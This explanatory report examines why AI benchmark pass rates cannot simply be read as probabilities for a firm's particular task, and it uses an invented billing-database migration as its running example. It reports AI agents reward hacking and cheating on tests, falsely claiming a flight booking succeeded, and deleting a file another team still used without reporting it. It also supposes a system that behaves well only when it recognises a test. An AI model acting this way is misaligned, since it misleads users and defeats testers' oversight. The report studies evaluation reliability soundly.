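# The reference class problem in reading AI benchmark scores as probabilities for real tasks

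## Benchmark scores and the question people ask of them

A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers, outside researchers and customers use to test AI systems. The result is usually a percentage, such as 80% of coding problems solved or cheating in 4% of runs. It describes past performance on tasks that somebody chose, but many people who plan to use the system read it as a forecast for their own tasks. Whether they can do so depends on which group of tasks the new task belongs with. Any task belongs to many groups with different success rates, and philosophers of probability call the difficulty of choosing among them the reference class problem.

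### What a pass rate counts

Most of the vocabulary comes from engineering practice. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines a task as a single test with set inputs and a set condition for success. An attempt, which Anthropic calls a "trial", is one run of the system on one task. Because a model's output varies from run to run, testers often have it attempt each task several times. The grader, which decides whether an attempt succeeds, can be a program that checks the result, a second AI model working from written criteria, or a person.

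In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, each task is a problem report from a popular software project written in Python. The system edits the project's code, and the grader then runs the project's own tests. An attempt passes only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking any that passed before. Scores rose from 40% to over 80% within one year.

A grader's verdict can differ from the user's. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test in which Claude Opus 4.5 used a loophole in the booking policy to find a better solution for the customer than the test's designers had foreseen, and the grader marked it as a failure. Conversely, an agent (an AI system that works through a task in many steps, using tools) may write "Your flight has been booked" when the database holds no reservation, and a grader that checks only the message will pass it.

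A benchmark score also depends on the software that feeds the model inputs, carries out its tool calls and returns the results, so a test of an agent always tests the model and this software together. A configuration is the model with its prompt, tools, surrounding software and settings. A score describes the configuration that was tested, and a customer who changes the prompt or removes a tool is running a different configuration.

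The pass rate is the share of attempts that the grader counts as successes. Suppose a toy benchmark has five tasks, and testers run one configuration three times on each:

| Task | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pass | pass | pass | 3 of 3 |
| B | pass | pass | pass | 3 of 3 |
| C | pass | pass | pass | 3 of 3 |
| D | fail | pass | pass | 2 of 3 |
| E | fail | pass | fail | 1 of 3 |

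Twelve of the fifteen attempts pass, a pass rate of 80%. If each pass counts as 1 and each failure as 0, the pass rate is the average of the fifteen numbers. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) defines benchmark scores in general this way, as the average of the scoring rule's outputs over the items in a dataset.

The 80% average hides differences between runs and between tasks. A tester who had run the benchmark only once would have reported 60%, 100% or 80%, depending on the run. No task in the table has a success rate of 80%. The configuration solved A, B and C every time and usually failed E. Anthropic notes that tasks in real tests also have their own success rates, perhaps 90% on one and 50% on another. The task-level success probability is the rate at which one configuration would succeed on one particular task over endless repeated attempts. Three attempts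 give only a rough estimate of it.

### Rates of success and rates of misbehaviour

The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, tests AI on the kinds of projects that clients post on freelancing sites such as Upwork and Fiverr. IT Brew reported in *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* that the best models now produce passable work about a fifth of the time. A year earlier, the best agent did so 2.5% of the time. A pass rate that rises eightfold in a year goes out of date quickly, because the configuration a customer can buy today is rarely the one that produced last year's figure.

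Testers use the same arithmetic to measure misbehaviour. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that a safety evaluation measures a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, while other tests measure what it can do. In a safety evaluation, the grader counts the times the model misbehaves, so a low percentage is good.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on 1 December by the AI security company Gray Swan (2026), is a current example. It publishes results from 17 safety benchmarks, including one on reward hacking, which means passing the check on a task by a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. The published rate is the "share of runs in which the agent cheated, mean of 25 scenarios". Among the 20 models listed, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and its GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, against 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini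 4 Hydrogen. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also carries out private evaluations for AI laboratories.

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the 25 scenarios are spread across 11 environments and that the testers run each variant of a scenario five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. The two highest rates were 50.9%, for xAI's Grok 4.7, and 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The margins of error are wide. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of 4.1%, with a confidence interval (a range showing the uncertainty in an estimate from limited data) from 1.2% to 7.8%.

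Readers need to know what a benchmark percentage is a percentage of. Faisal writes that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of scenarios, but the benchmark has only 25 scenarios, so cheating in even one would be 4%. The figure can only be the share of runs in which the model cheated, averaged over the scenarios. This average doesn't show how the cheating was distributed. A model that cheated in every run of one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, and so would a model that cheated in 4% of the runs of every scenario. A customer whose work resembles that one scenario would find the two models very different.

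Gray Swan itself treats the rate as a guide to ordinary use. In a passage quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, it argues that the target should be close to zero because "agents meet chances like these many times a day". If Claude Opus 5.5 met 100 such chances in a week and the 4.1% rate held, it would cheat about four times on average. But the same model cheats 11% of the time on CheatBench, the Center for AI Safety's cheating benchmark, according to IT Brew, and at that rate it would cheat about eleven times in the same week. The two benchmarks put the model in different situations, and neither is a sample of any particular customer's week. Configuration also matters. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that an instruction as plain as "Do your own work" can sometimes keep the tendency in check.

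### The question, and an example to carry it

If a system passes 80% of a benchmark, how likely is it to succeed at a particular task someone wants done? This report uses an invented example throughout.

A coding agent has passed 400 of 500 public coding tasks (80%), with one attempt at each. A firm wants it to migrate an old billing database, which means moving the records and the programs that depend on them to a newer system without losing or altering anything. The migration is a deployed task, meaning a task someone gives an AI system in actual use rather than as a test. Before deciding, the firm's engineers tried the same configuration on 20 tasks from their own code, and it solved 9 (45%).

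The firm's small trial is ordinary good practice. Anthropic calls 20 to 50 simple tasks from real failures a great start for a team building its own tests, because changes to a young system tend to have large effects, which a small sample can reveal. Estimating a rate takes a larger sample. One more success among the firm's 20 tasks would have moved its figure by five percentage points, while one more among the public benchmark's 500 would have moved that figure by a fifth of a point. The firm therefore has a precise estimate for other people's code, an imprecise one for its own, and none for billing migrations.

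A manager who says "80% on the benchmark, so an 80% chance for us" is using what philosophers call a statistical syllogism, which infers the probability that one member of a group has a property from the share of the group that has it. The manager who says 45% is making the same inference from a different group.

Some inferences from the 80% are safer than that one. Freiesleben and Zezulka set out three conditions for a benchmark score to estimate performance on new cases of the same kind. The test items must be independent of the model, so that, for instance, none of them appeared in its training. They must be drawn independently from a single source, and there must be enough of them. The first condition is a worry for any public benchmark, which is why Gray Swan keeps its test items private. If all three conditions hold, the 80% is a fair estimate of how often the agent would pass further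 tasks from the same source as the 500. The billing database came from a different source, so the firm needs a further assumption to link the two, and it can't get that assumption from the score.

Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, argue that evaluations are inferences, though they look like simple measurements, and that most report a single number with no margin of error. To test how much exact wording matters, they gave seven small open models eight sets of questions, both in the original wording and in rephrased versions that asked for the same thing. In 38 of the 56 comparisons, the original wording gave a systematically different score, sometimes higher and sometimes lower, by up to 15 percentage points. These models had at most seven billion parameters and are far weaker than the current leaders, so the 15-point gap may well not carry over, but Jo and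 Wilson also found the bias in GPT-4.1, a much stronger model. If rewording alone can shift a score, moving from tidy public tasks to an old billing system could shift it further, and the firm's 9 out of 20 is a hint that it does.

### Frequency, probability, conditional probability, independence

A frequency is a share of recorded cases, calculated without any assumption about future ones. The agent passed 400 of the 500 public tasks, so its pass frequency is 400/500 = 0.80.

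A probability is a number from 0 to 1 for how likely something is, including something that has not happened yet. If the migration has a probability of 0.80 of succeeding, it has a probability of 0.20 of failing. A frequency directly gives a probability when one case is drawn at random from the cases counted. If you write the 500 results on slips of paper, shake them in a hat and draw one blind, the probability of drawing a pass is 400/500. The firm's billing database was not drawn at random from the benchmark, so 400/500 does not directly give the probability that its migration will succeed.

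A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another is true. If we put the firm's 20 results into the hat with the 500 public ones, the hat holds 520 slips, of which 409 are passes, so a blind draw gives a pass with probability 409/520, or about 0.79. Suppose someone then glimpses the drawn slip and says that it comes from the firm's own code. Only 20 slips fit that description and 9 of them are passes, so the probability of a pass, given that the slip is the firm's, is 9/20 = 0.45. The probability changes, even though the slip is the same, because we now count passes among the firm's 20 slips instead of all 520.

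The probability that two outcomes both happen is the product of their separate probabilities only if the outcomes are independent, meaning that learning one does not change the probability of the other. Anthropic applies this rule to repeated attempts, calculating that an agent with a 75% chance of passing each attempt passes three in a row with probability 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.42. In the billing migration, if the old system has no documentation and the agent misreads one table of customer records, it will probably misread the next one in the same way. The first failure then makes the second more likely, so multiplying scores across the steps of the job as if they were independent will give the wrong answer.

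## The statistical syllogism behind the reading

The manager's step from "80% on the benchmark" to "an 80% chance for us" has the same form as reasoning that insurers, weather forecasters and doctors rely on. In *Two Problems of Direct Inference*, Thorn gives the example of a neighbour's dog called Flint. Given that 5% of dogs have fleas, a person may in some circumstances infer that the probability that Flint has fleas is 0.05. It is hard to specify those circumstances, and Thorn (2007) observed in *Three Problems of Direct Inference* that nobody had even claimed to have adequate criteria.

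### The form of the argument

Thorn, in *Direct Inference from Imprecise Frequencies*, writes the inference as a schema:

From c ∈ R and freq(T|R) = r, infer that PROB(c ∈ T) = r.

Here c is the single case, and ∈ means "is a member of". R is the reference class, the set used to calculate the frequency. T is the set of things that have the property in question. Thorn calls T the target class, and other writers call it the attribute class. The expression freq(T|R) is the share of R's members that are also in T, and PROB is the probability a person should assign, given their evidence. In the example, c is Flint, R is the set of dogs, T is the set of animals with fleas and r is 0.05. Philosophers also call a statistical syllogism a direct inference.

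Pollock (2009), in *Probabilities for AI*, calls a probability "generic" if it is about a class and "singular" if it is about one member. In his example, a doctor is treating Herman, an adult man of Slavic descent. The doctor may know how common lactose intolerance is among such men, but the treatment depends on how likely Herman is to have it. A pass rate is also generic, and the firm needs a singular probability.

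In a deductive syllogism, true premises guarantee the conclusion. If the agent passes every coding task, and the migration is a coding task, then the agent passes the migration. Learning more about the migration can't make this argument invalid, and if the agent fails, one of the premises was false. A statistical syllogism is defeasible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* explains that defeasible reasoning is rationally compelling but not deductively valid. The premises support the conclusion, but new information can remove that support even if every premise is still true.

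### The benchmark reading, premise by premise

Put into this form, the manager's argument runs:

1. The agent passed 80% of the benchmark's tasks.
2. The billing migration is one of the benchmark's tasks.
3. Therefore, the probability that the agent will pass the billing migration is 0.8.

The first premise is true, but the migration is not one of the 500 tasks. Nearly all the tasks people give AI systems in practice are also absent from the benchmark. If a task does appear there, the firm could look up the agent's result on that task and would have little need for the average.

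Even an identical task might fall outside the reference class, because the score was measured on one configuration at one time. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) lists five things that must match between a test and a use: the system, the population of cases, the operating conditions, the outcome recorded and the period. A firm that waits for the next version of the model, for instance, changes both the system and the period.

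The manager's natural reply is that the migration is a coding task and the benchmark consists of coding tasks. This puts the migration into a wider class, but nobody has measured the agent's pass rate on that class, so the argument now has to establish it. It becomes two inferences, which need more premises:

1. The agent passed 80% of the 500 benchmark tasks.
2. The 500 tasks are a fair sample of a wider population of tasks.
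3. Therefore, the agent would pass about 80% of that population.
4. The billing migration belongs to that population.
5. The firm knows nothing else about the migration that bears on whether the agent will pass.
6. Therefore, the probability that the agent will pass the billing migration is about 0.8.

Reasoning from the 500 tasks to the population is inverse inference, and reasoning from the population to the migration is direct inference.

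### From the benchmark's tasks to a population

*New Report*, a 2026 announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), names the two rates that the inverse inference connects. Benchmark accuracy is the success rate on the questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is the success rate over the larger population of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy have wider margins of error because they must account for which questions happened to be included in the benchmark. Two models can therefore differ significantly on benchmark accuracy without differing significantly on generalized accuracy.

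Thorn justifies generalizing from 500 tasks to thousands of others by counting possible samples. Nearly all the large samples that could be drawn from a population have close to the same success rate as the population. Thorn quotes a theorem that if a sample has at least 1/(4ε²δ) members, then more than a share 1 − δ of all samples of that size come within ε of the population's rate. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 500. So more than 95% of all possible sets of 500 tasks have a pass rate within ten percentage points of the population's, whatever the population is. For sets of 20, the size of the firm's own trial, the same 95% guarantee holds only to within 50 points, which makes it almost useless. These are worst-case figures, and ordinary statistical methods give a narrower range. From the firm's 9 out of 20, they estimate a pass rate between about 26% and 66%.

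On this account, the inverse inference is a statistical syllogism too. Its reference class is the set of all possible samples of 500 tasks, its attribute class is the set of samples that resemble the population, and the benchmark is the single case. Like other statistical syllogisms, it fails when someone knows something special about the case, such as how a benchmark's makers chose its tasks. People usually do know this. SWE-bench Verified, for example, takes all its tasks from popular Python projects, so it is nothing like a random sample of all the programming that firms want done.

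For both premises to hold, the firm needs a single population that includes the migration and that the 500 tasks fairly represent. The tasks may well be a fair sample of problem reports from popular Python projects, but the migration is not one of those reports. If the firm widens the population to all coding work, the migration belongs, but the tasks are no longer a fair sample. There may be no population that meets both conditions, which is easy to miss because the phrase "coding tasks" fits both the narrow and the broad definition. Reynolds argues more generally that two well-supported inferences form a supported chain only if the conclusion of one is the starting point of the other, and warns that a broad shared noun can hide a mismatch between the two.

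Fair sampling can be hard even for people who try to copy a benchmark. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss ImageNet, a benchmark in which systems assign pictures to categories. In 2019, Recht and colleagues built a new set of pictures by following ImageNet's original collection procedure, and existing models scored about 11% to 14% worse on it. They attributed the drop to subtle differences in how the two sets were assembled. The models' ranking stayed the same, however, and Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet is stronger evidence of which model is better than of how often a model will be right. If coding benchmarks behave the same way, a firm can use them more reliably to choose between two agents than to estimate the probability that an agent will succeed at a single job.

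### What else the firm knows about the task

Suppose the firm does have a suitable population of 10,000 coding tasks, of which the agent would pass 8,000. The code is in a rare language in 200 of these tasks, and the agent would pass only 60 of those. While the firm knows only that its migration is one of the 10,000, it can reasonably assign a probability of 0.8 to the agent passing. Then an engineer finds that the old billing programs are in the rare language. The agent would still pass 80% of the 10,000, and the migration is still one of them, so both premises of the direct inference remain true. Yet the firm should give up 0.8, and if it knows the figures for the rare language, it should adopt 60/200, or 0.3.

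The discovery about the language is a defeater, information that cancels a defeasible inference without making its premises false. In *Defeasible Reasoning*, Pollock distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion is false. If the agent lost a third of the records in a rehearsal of the migration, the firm would have a reason to expect failure. An undercutting defeater removes the premises' support for the conclusion without being evidence against it. If the firm learned that the agent had seen the benchmark's solutions during training, it would lose its grounds for expecting 80% but would gain no particular reason to expect failure. On Pollock's account, the rare language is an undercutting defeater because it is more specific information that lowers the probability.

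The firm probably won't know that the agent passes 60 of the 200. It may know only that the agent does no better on the rare language than on code in general, so the rate there is between 0% and 80%. Philosophers disagree about whether that is enough to defeat the inference from the broader class. Thorn reports that on the best-developed theories, including Pollock's, a narrower class overrides a broader one only if their conclusions contradict each other, and 0.8 is consistent with "between 0 and 0.8". Thorn objects that these theories allow the broader inference too readily in such cases, and holds that even slight information about the narrower class defeats it. Thorn seems right about the billing system, because 0.8 is the highest rate the firm's information allows, and a firm that kept planning with it would be planning on the best case.

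The general rule here is Rudolf Carnap's 1950 requirement of total evidence, under which a person who applies a probability to a particular case should base it on all the relevant evidence available. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, Carnap treated the requirement as part of the methodology of induction. Patrick Suppes, in *Probabilistic Inference and the Concept of Total Evidence*, was suspicious of it because deductive logic has no such rule. Deductive logic doesn't need one because extra information never undermines a valid deduction. Where extra information can undermine a conclusion, people need some rule about how much of it to consider. Suppes's objection is about the rule's place in logic and gives the firm no reason to ignore what its engineers know.

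The requirement covers the evidence a person has, so two people can reasonably hold different probabilities for the same migration. A manager who has not heard about the language may say 0.8 while the engineer says 0.3. The requirement does rule out selective quotation, such as a manager citing the 80% and leaving out the firm's own 9 out of 20. It doesn't settle what to conclude when the two rates conflict.

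### Passing the tests and doing the job

In the errors described so far, the firm gets the reference class wrong by taking its rate from a set of tasks that does not include the migration, or from one that more specific knowledge overrides. A reader can also get the attribute class wrong, by taking the frequency of one property and drawing a conclusion about another. The 80% is the share of tasks on which the agent's work passed the grader's tests, but the firm wants to know whether the migration will keep every customer record intact. Reading "passed the tests" as "did the job" is an attribute class error even if the benchmark is a perfect sample of the firm's own work.

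To estimate how often the work will be sound, the firm needs to know how often work that passes is sound and how often work that fails is sound anyway. Suppose the probability of passing really is 0.8 and failed migrations are never sound. If 95% of passing migrations are sound, meaning they keep every record intact, the probability of a sound migration is 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. If only 60% are, it is 0.48. The score gives no reason to prefer one of these figures over the other. A larger benchmark with the same grader would not help, since it would only measure the pass rate more precisely.

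Reynolds gives a hypothetical legal example in which two high percentages fail to reveal a serious fault. A model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when the testers supply the materials, and lawyers who review drafts from a research tool catch 99% of the invented citations. But the tool also overlooks a decisive precedent on 20% of requests, and the lawyers have no instruction to search for missing ones. A fifth of the finished memos therefore contain a substantive defect that neither percentage measures.

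The same gap appears in a real benchmark, ImageNet, which counts a system as correct if the right label is among its five guesses. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that a system gets full marks for a picture of a miniature schnauzer if it guesses "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan". Someone who wants software to identify what is in a picture would not call that a success.

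### A probability of 0.8 and a prediction of success

Even when every premise holds, the conclusion is only that the migration has a 0.8 probability of passing. Concluding that it will pass is a further step, which some versions of the statistical syllogism take. In Pollock's version, if the probability that a G is an F is above 0.5, then something's being a G is a defeasible reason to believe that it is an F, and the higher the probability, the stronger the reason.

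Lotteries show the danger in this. In a fair lottery with a million tickets and one winner, each ticket is almost certain to lose. Someone who concludes that each ticket will lose has concluded that no ticket will win, which is false. Similarly, if the firm had 100 tasks, each with a 0.8 probability of passing, believing that each one would pass would mean expecting 100 passes, when the sensible forecast is about 80.

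Pollock (1994), in *Justification and Defeat*, adds an argument that we are justified in believing only that a lottery ticket is very unlikely to win, not that it will lose. Buying a one-dollar ticket with one chance in a million of winning a billion dollars is clearly rational, but a person who was justified in believing that the ticket will lose should refuse it whatever the prize. Others, including Henry Kyburg, who devised the lottery paradox, hold that it is reasonable to conclude that a single ticket will lose.

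Whoever is right about lotteries, the firm needs the probability to decide what precautions to take. Suppose a failed migration would cost $500,000 and a $20,000 full backup would prevent that loss. If the probability of failure is 0.2, the expected loss without a backup is $100,000, so the backup is well worth buying. A manager who had rounded the 0.8 probability of success up to "it will succeed" would consider the backup a waste of money.

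### Perfect records that support nothing

The assumptions matter even when the score is 100%. A program could consist only of a table that pairs the exact wording of each of the 500 public tasks with a correct solution. It would pass all 500 but return nothing for the billing migration or any other task not in the table.

A system that can tell whether it is being tested could work carefully and never cheat when it recognises a test, but otherwise cheat whenever that is easier. Its record on a safety benchmark would be spotless, but would not show how it behaves in ordinary use.

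Both cases resemble a puzzle of Nelson Goodman's that Reynolds applies to benchmarks. Every emerald examined so far is green. Every one is also "grue", meaning green if first examined before a certain future date and blue if not. The observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two statements imply different colors for emeralds first examined after that date. Examining more emeralds before then can't show which statement is true. In the same way, a perfect benchmark record fits "can program" and "can solve these 500 tasks" equally well.

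Testing is still useful, because each of these cases breaks a particular assumption that testers can examine. The table breaks the assumption that the tasks are independent of the system, and testers can expose it by setting new, unpublished tasks. The system that recognises tests could pass those too, if they still looked like tests. To rely on its record, the firm would have to assume that the system behaves the same whether or not it is being tested. The firm knows that no deployed task is a test, so if being tested does affect behaviour, that knowledge defeats the inference from the test record to any deployed task. To check the assumption, testers need tests that the system can't tell apart from ordinary work.

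*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that regulators require such checks. Developers who cite evaluations as evidence of safety would have to publish the assumptions behind them and justify each one, and outside experts would review the justifications. One assumption is that the testers drew out everything the model can do. Another is that a model that fails the test task could not manage the dangerous task it stands for. Barnett and Thiergart judged that developers could not yet justify many of these assumptions well. They thought that developers should probably still run the evaluations, because the results are informative, but that nobody should use them to argue that a system is safe until the assumptions have support.

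## One task, many classes: the reference class problem

Under the requirement of total evidence, the firm must consider everything it knows about the migration. But the different facts it knows put the migration in different classes of tasks, each with its own pass rate. Philosophers have worried about this problem since the nineteenth century, mostly using human lives as the example.

### John Smith's many classes

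The English logician John Venn described this problem in a book first published in 1866. Suppose that eight in ten men aged fifty live another eleven years, and someone wants to know whether John Smith, who is fifty, will reach sixty-one. But Smith is also English and has tuberculosis, and insurers charged men with tuberculosis far more because they died sooner. Venn's point was that every individual thing has an indefinite number of properties and so belongs to an indefinite number of classes. Nothing about Smith determines which class is the right one to use.

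True percentages can support conflicting conclusions about the same case, which true premises in a deductive argument never do. Venn supposed that 98 in 100 men aged thirty live another year, but only 90 in 100 residents of India and 20 in 100 men with cancer do. A man of thirty who lives in India and has cancer belongs to all three groups. The three figures can all be true, yet they give him chances of 0.98, 0.90 and 0.20 of living another year.

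When one class lies inside another, most people prefer the narrower one as long as it has enough members, and the philosopher Hans Reichenbach later made this a rule. Choosing between classes that merely overlap is harder. Venn imagined that living in Madeira harms nine in ten English people and benefits nine in ten consumptives. These figures don't settle whether a consumptive Englishman should go, because they are compatible with almost all consumptive English people dying there or almost all recovering. Venn thought that a doctor forced to choose would go by the figure for consumptives, because the state of the lungs matters more to health than birthplace does. That judgment relies on medical knowledge beyond the two percentages.

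Reichenbach also named the problem. His 1949 statement of it is now the standard one, according to *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (Devanesan, 2023). To find the probability of a single future event, one must first put the event into a suitable class, and different classes give different probabilities.

Alan Hájek, a philosopher of probability, wrote more generally in 2007 that the problem arises when people can classify a proposition in various ways and its probability changes with the classification. The migration may belong to the class of tasks started on a Tuesday, but this doesn't matter if the agent passes as often on Tuesdays as on other days.

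### Alfred at the rodeo

Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, turn Hájek's account into a formal definition. Let e be a single case, such as the migration, and let F(e) be 1 if the case has the property of interest and 0 if it does not. Let S₁ and S₂ be reference classes. From samples, people can estimate Pr[F(e) = 1 | e ∈ S₁], the share of S₁'s members that have the property, provided S₁ is large enough. They cannot measure Pr[F(e) = 1 | e], the probability for this one case. The problem arises for e when:

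- e belongs to both S₁ and S₂;
- neither class lies inside the other;
- Pr[F(e) = 1 | e ∈ S₁] ≠ Pr[F(e) = 1 | e ∈ S₂].

Counting only cases exactly like e does not work, as Roth and Tolbert show with the example of Alice, whose life insurer wants the probability that she will die within a year. The insurer would find nobody identical to Alice in every way, so it has to include people who differ from her. It can match them to her on age, weight, medical history or some mixture, and each choice gives a different death rate. Roth and Tolbert think that using a machine-learning model would not solve the problem, because training one amounts to forming such groups automatically. They argue that the problem eases for forecasts about many people at once, but not for a forecast about Alice alone.

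Roth and Tolbert's main example is the gatecrasher case, which Cohen devised in 1977. The organisers of a rodeo want to know whether one spectator, Alfred, got in without paying. In the version that Roth and Tolbert quote, 99% of all spectators failed to pay, but only 10% of the former boy scouts and 33% of the Canadians did. Alfred is a Canadian former scout, so the probability that he did not pay is 0.99, 0.10 or 0.33, depending on which class is used.

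The former scouts and the Canadians are both subsets of the crowd, so preferring narrower classes rules out the crowd's figure of 0.99. It doesn't decide between 0.10 and 0.33, because neither group contains the other. The class of Canadian former scouts would settle the matter, but Alfred is its only member, and nobody knows whether he paid.

The choice of class could decide a lawsuit. Civil courts rule on the balance of probabilities, which people usually take to mean a probability above 0.5. Alfred would be liable if the court used the figure for the crowd, but not if it used either of the others. Even an undisputed figure might not be enough to hold him liable. Bolinger, in *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations*, discusses a simpler version with 500 spectators and only 25 fares sold, so the probability that Alfred did not pay is 0.95. Bolinger argues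 that a court still should not hold him liable on that evidence alone, because it would run an unacceptable risk of wronging someone who had paid. How high a probability must be before anyone acts on it depends on how bad a mistake would be, and this is a separate question from which class to use.

Sometimes a better reference class is easy to see. The historian John Hope Franklin was one of the few black members of the Cosmos Club in Washington, where most of the attendants were black and all of them wore uniforms. Franklin was not in uniform, but a white woman there handed him her coat check and ordered him to bring her coat. Roth and Tolbert say that she chose the wrong reference class by relying on race when she could have relied on clothing.

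### The classes of the billing migration

The firm's engineers have nothing as decisive as a uniform to go on. They can describe the migration in at least five ways:

| Class | What it takes into account | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks | The agent must write or change programs | Almost everything specific to this job |
| Database work | Records must survive the move | The age of the programs |
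| Old code | Missing documentation, outdated languages | Whether the job touches stored records |
| Long tasks | Many chances to go wrong | What the steps are |
| This firm's tasks | The firm's own systems and habits | The length and type of the job |

The class of coding tasks includes all the others and is the least informative. The other four overlap only partly. Plenty of database work involves new systems, plenty of old code has nothing to do with databases, and the firm's 20 trial tasks may all have been short. The class of long jobs on old database code at this firm would reflect everything in the table. But the migration may be the only such job the firm ever does, which would leave it in the same position as Alfred.

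Better statistics for the separate rows would not necessarily help. Suppose the agent passes 90 of 100 database tasks and 30 of 100 tasks on old code, and 10 tasks belong to both sets. The agent may have failed all 10 shared tasks, which would account for every database failure, and passed 30 of the other 90 tasks on old code. Or it may have passed all 10, along with 80 of the other database tasks and 20 of the other tasks on old code. The two percentages fit any pass rate on old database code from 0% to 100%. Someone with the task-by-task results could look up the 10 shared tasks, which is a good reason to ask for those results as well as the averages.

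### Is there one true probability?

Hájek separates two problems. The metaphysical problem is whether the migration has one true probability of passing, given that 0.8 and 0.45 are both available. The epistemological problem is which number the firm should act on.

Hájek answers the metaphysical problem by arguing that a probability is always the probability of one thing given another. Textbooks usually start from unconditional probabilities and define conditional ones by a ratio, Pr(A | B) = Pr(A and B) / Pr(B). For the firm's slips in the hat, this gives 9/520 divided by 20/520, the same 9/20 as counting them directly. Hájek reverses the order and treats conditional probability as basic. Asking for the one true probability that the migration will pass is then like asking how far away Leeds is without saying from where. Leeds is much closer to Manchester than to London, but neither distance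 is more correct than the other.

This dissolves the metaphysical problem, but Hájek concedes that the epistemological one remains. A manager who accepts that the probability is 0.8 given one class and 0.45 given another still has to decide whether to let the agent start.

The mathematician Richard von Mises would have rejected the manager's question, because he defined probability as the value that a frequency approaches in an endless series of similar cases. Under that definition, a single case has no probability. A good argument for this view is that John Smith's figure changes when an insurer moves him from one table to another, though nothing about Smith has changed, so the figure looks like a property of the table. Venn likewise held that such figures describe groups, and that we learn nothing about John Smith as an individual from two different rates.

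On this view, probabilities can still guide a policy for many cases. Venn noted that an insurance office could charge consumptive English clients by either table and come out right in the long run. It would have trouble only once those clients noticed that consumptives paid less to go to Madeira and all presented themselves as consumptives, which would make both tables wrong. A firm that gives an agent hundreds of jobs a year can use a pass rate similarly. A firm with one billing database still has to decide, but von Mises's theory gives it no probability to use.

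Other philosophers, beginning with Karl Popper, hold that a single case has its own probability, which they call a propensity. This is the tendency of a physical set-up to produce an outcome, as a loaded die tends to land on six. Devanesan notes that a hundred tosses of one die measure its propensity well because the tosses are alike, whereas the patients in a medical study differ. Running an agent on 500 different benchmark tasks is like studying 500 patients. Running one configuration of the agent repeatedly on the same task is more like tossing one die, and the long-run success rate is the task-level success probability.

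The firm therefore has an option that doctors lack. It can copy the billing database and have the agent migrate the copy twenty times. The resulting rate would still describe a class, because a copy with no customers using it differs from the live system, but that class would be much closer to the real job than any in the table. If one rehearsal keeps every record intact, the firm may be able to put that migrated copy into service, and it would then no longer need a probability.

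### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian would say that the firm does not need to choose a class. For Bayesians, a probability is a credence, a degree of belief reflected in the odds at which a person would bet. An engineer's credence that the migration will pass is Pr(pass | everything the engineer knows), and that knowledge includes the public score, the firm's trial, the database, the old code and the length of the job. This single number meets the requirement of total evidence because it takes into account everything the engineer knows.

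If the agent passes 90% of database tasks and 30% of tasks on old code, and nobody has results for database tasks on old code, the engineer has to estimate the chance of success using prior opinions about how the two features combine. One engineer may expect the database's structure to help the agent through the undocumented programs, and settle on 0.7. Another may expect hidden rules in those programs to corrupt the records, and settle on 0.2. Both have used all the evidence, and both can be coherent, meaning that their credences obey the rules of probability and nobody could offer them a set of bets on which they are certain to lose.

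Hájek replies that a theory requiring only coherence permits almost any credences. In Devanesan's example, someone can coherently be 99% sure that the sun will explode tomorrow and 1% sure that it won't. Hájek calls such accounts "no-theory" theories because they don't make clear why probability should guide anyone's decisions. If credences must also respect observed frequencies, the Bayesian has to specify which frequencies, which again means choosing a reference class. Hájek makes the same argument against versions of the other main interpretations. A propensity theorist, for instance, has to specify which conditions count as repeating the set-up.

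This firm has only one migration, so it can't rely on the Bayesian answer that different starting points do little harm in the long run. That answer works for a firm with a hundred migrations, because two engineers who watch them all will usually end up with similar estimates, however far apart they began.

### Fuller and Devanesan on a patient's risk

Doctors face the same problem whenever they apply a study to a patient. Fuller (2020), in *Epidemiological Evidence*, discusses a chart that helps patients decide whether to take a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. In the low-risk population it describes, 3% of people have a heart attack within ten years without the drug and 2% have one with it. Fuller argues that medicine treats the 3% as a propensity of the individual patient, which the study behind the chart did not measure. Nobody knows whether heart attacks are matters of chance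 in that sense. If biology determines each outcome, no patient's own probability is 3%, because each is either 0% or 100%.

Fuller proposes treating the 3% as the credence a doctor should have if the study is the only evidence. The doctor is like someone who has drawn a ball at random from an urn where 3 balls in 100 are light gray, and who knows nothing else about the ball. Fuller accepts that this credence reflects a fact about the population and leaves out what is particular to the person.

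Fuller also warns against reading too much into a change in an average. A drop from 3% to 2% could mean that the statin prevents one heart attack per hundred people, or that it prevents three and causes two. Similarly, if an update raises the coding agent's score from 400 to 405 out of 500, the agent may solve five new tasks and still solve all the old ones, or it may solve fifteen new tasks and fail ten it used to solve. A customer whose work resembles one of those ten tasks would be worse off with the higher-scoring version.

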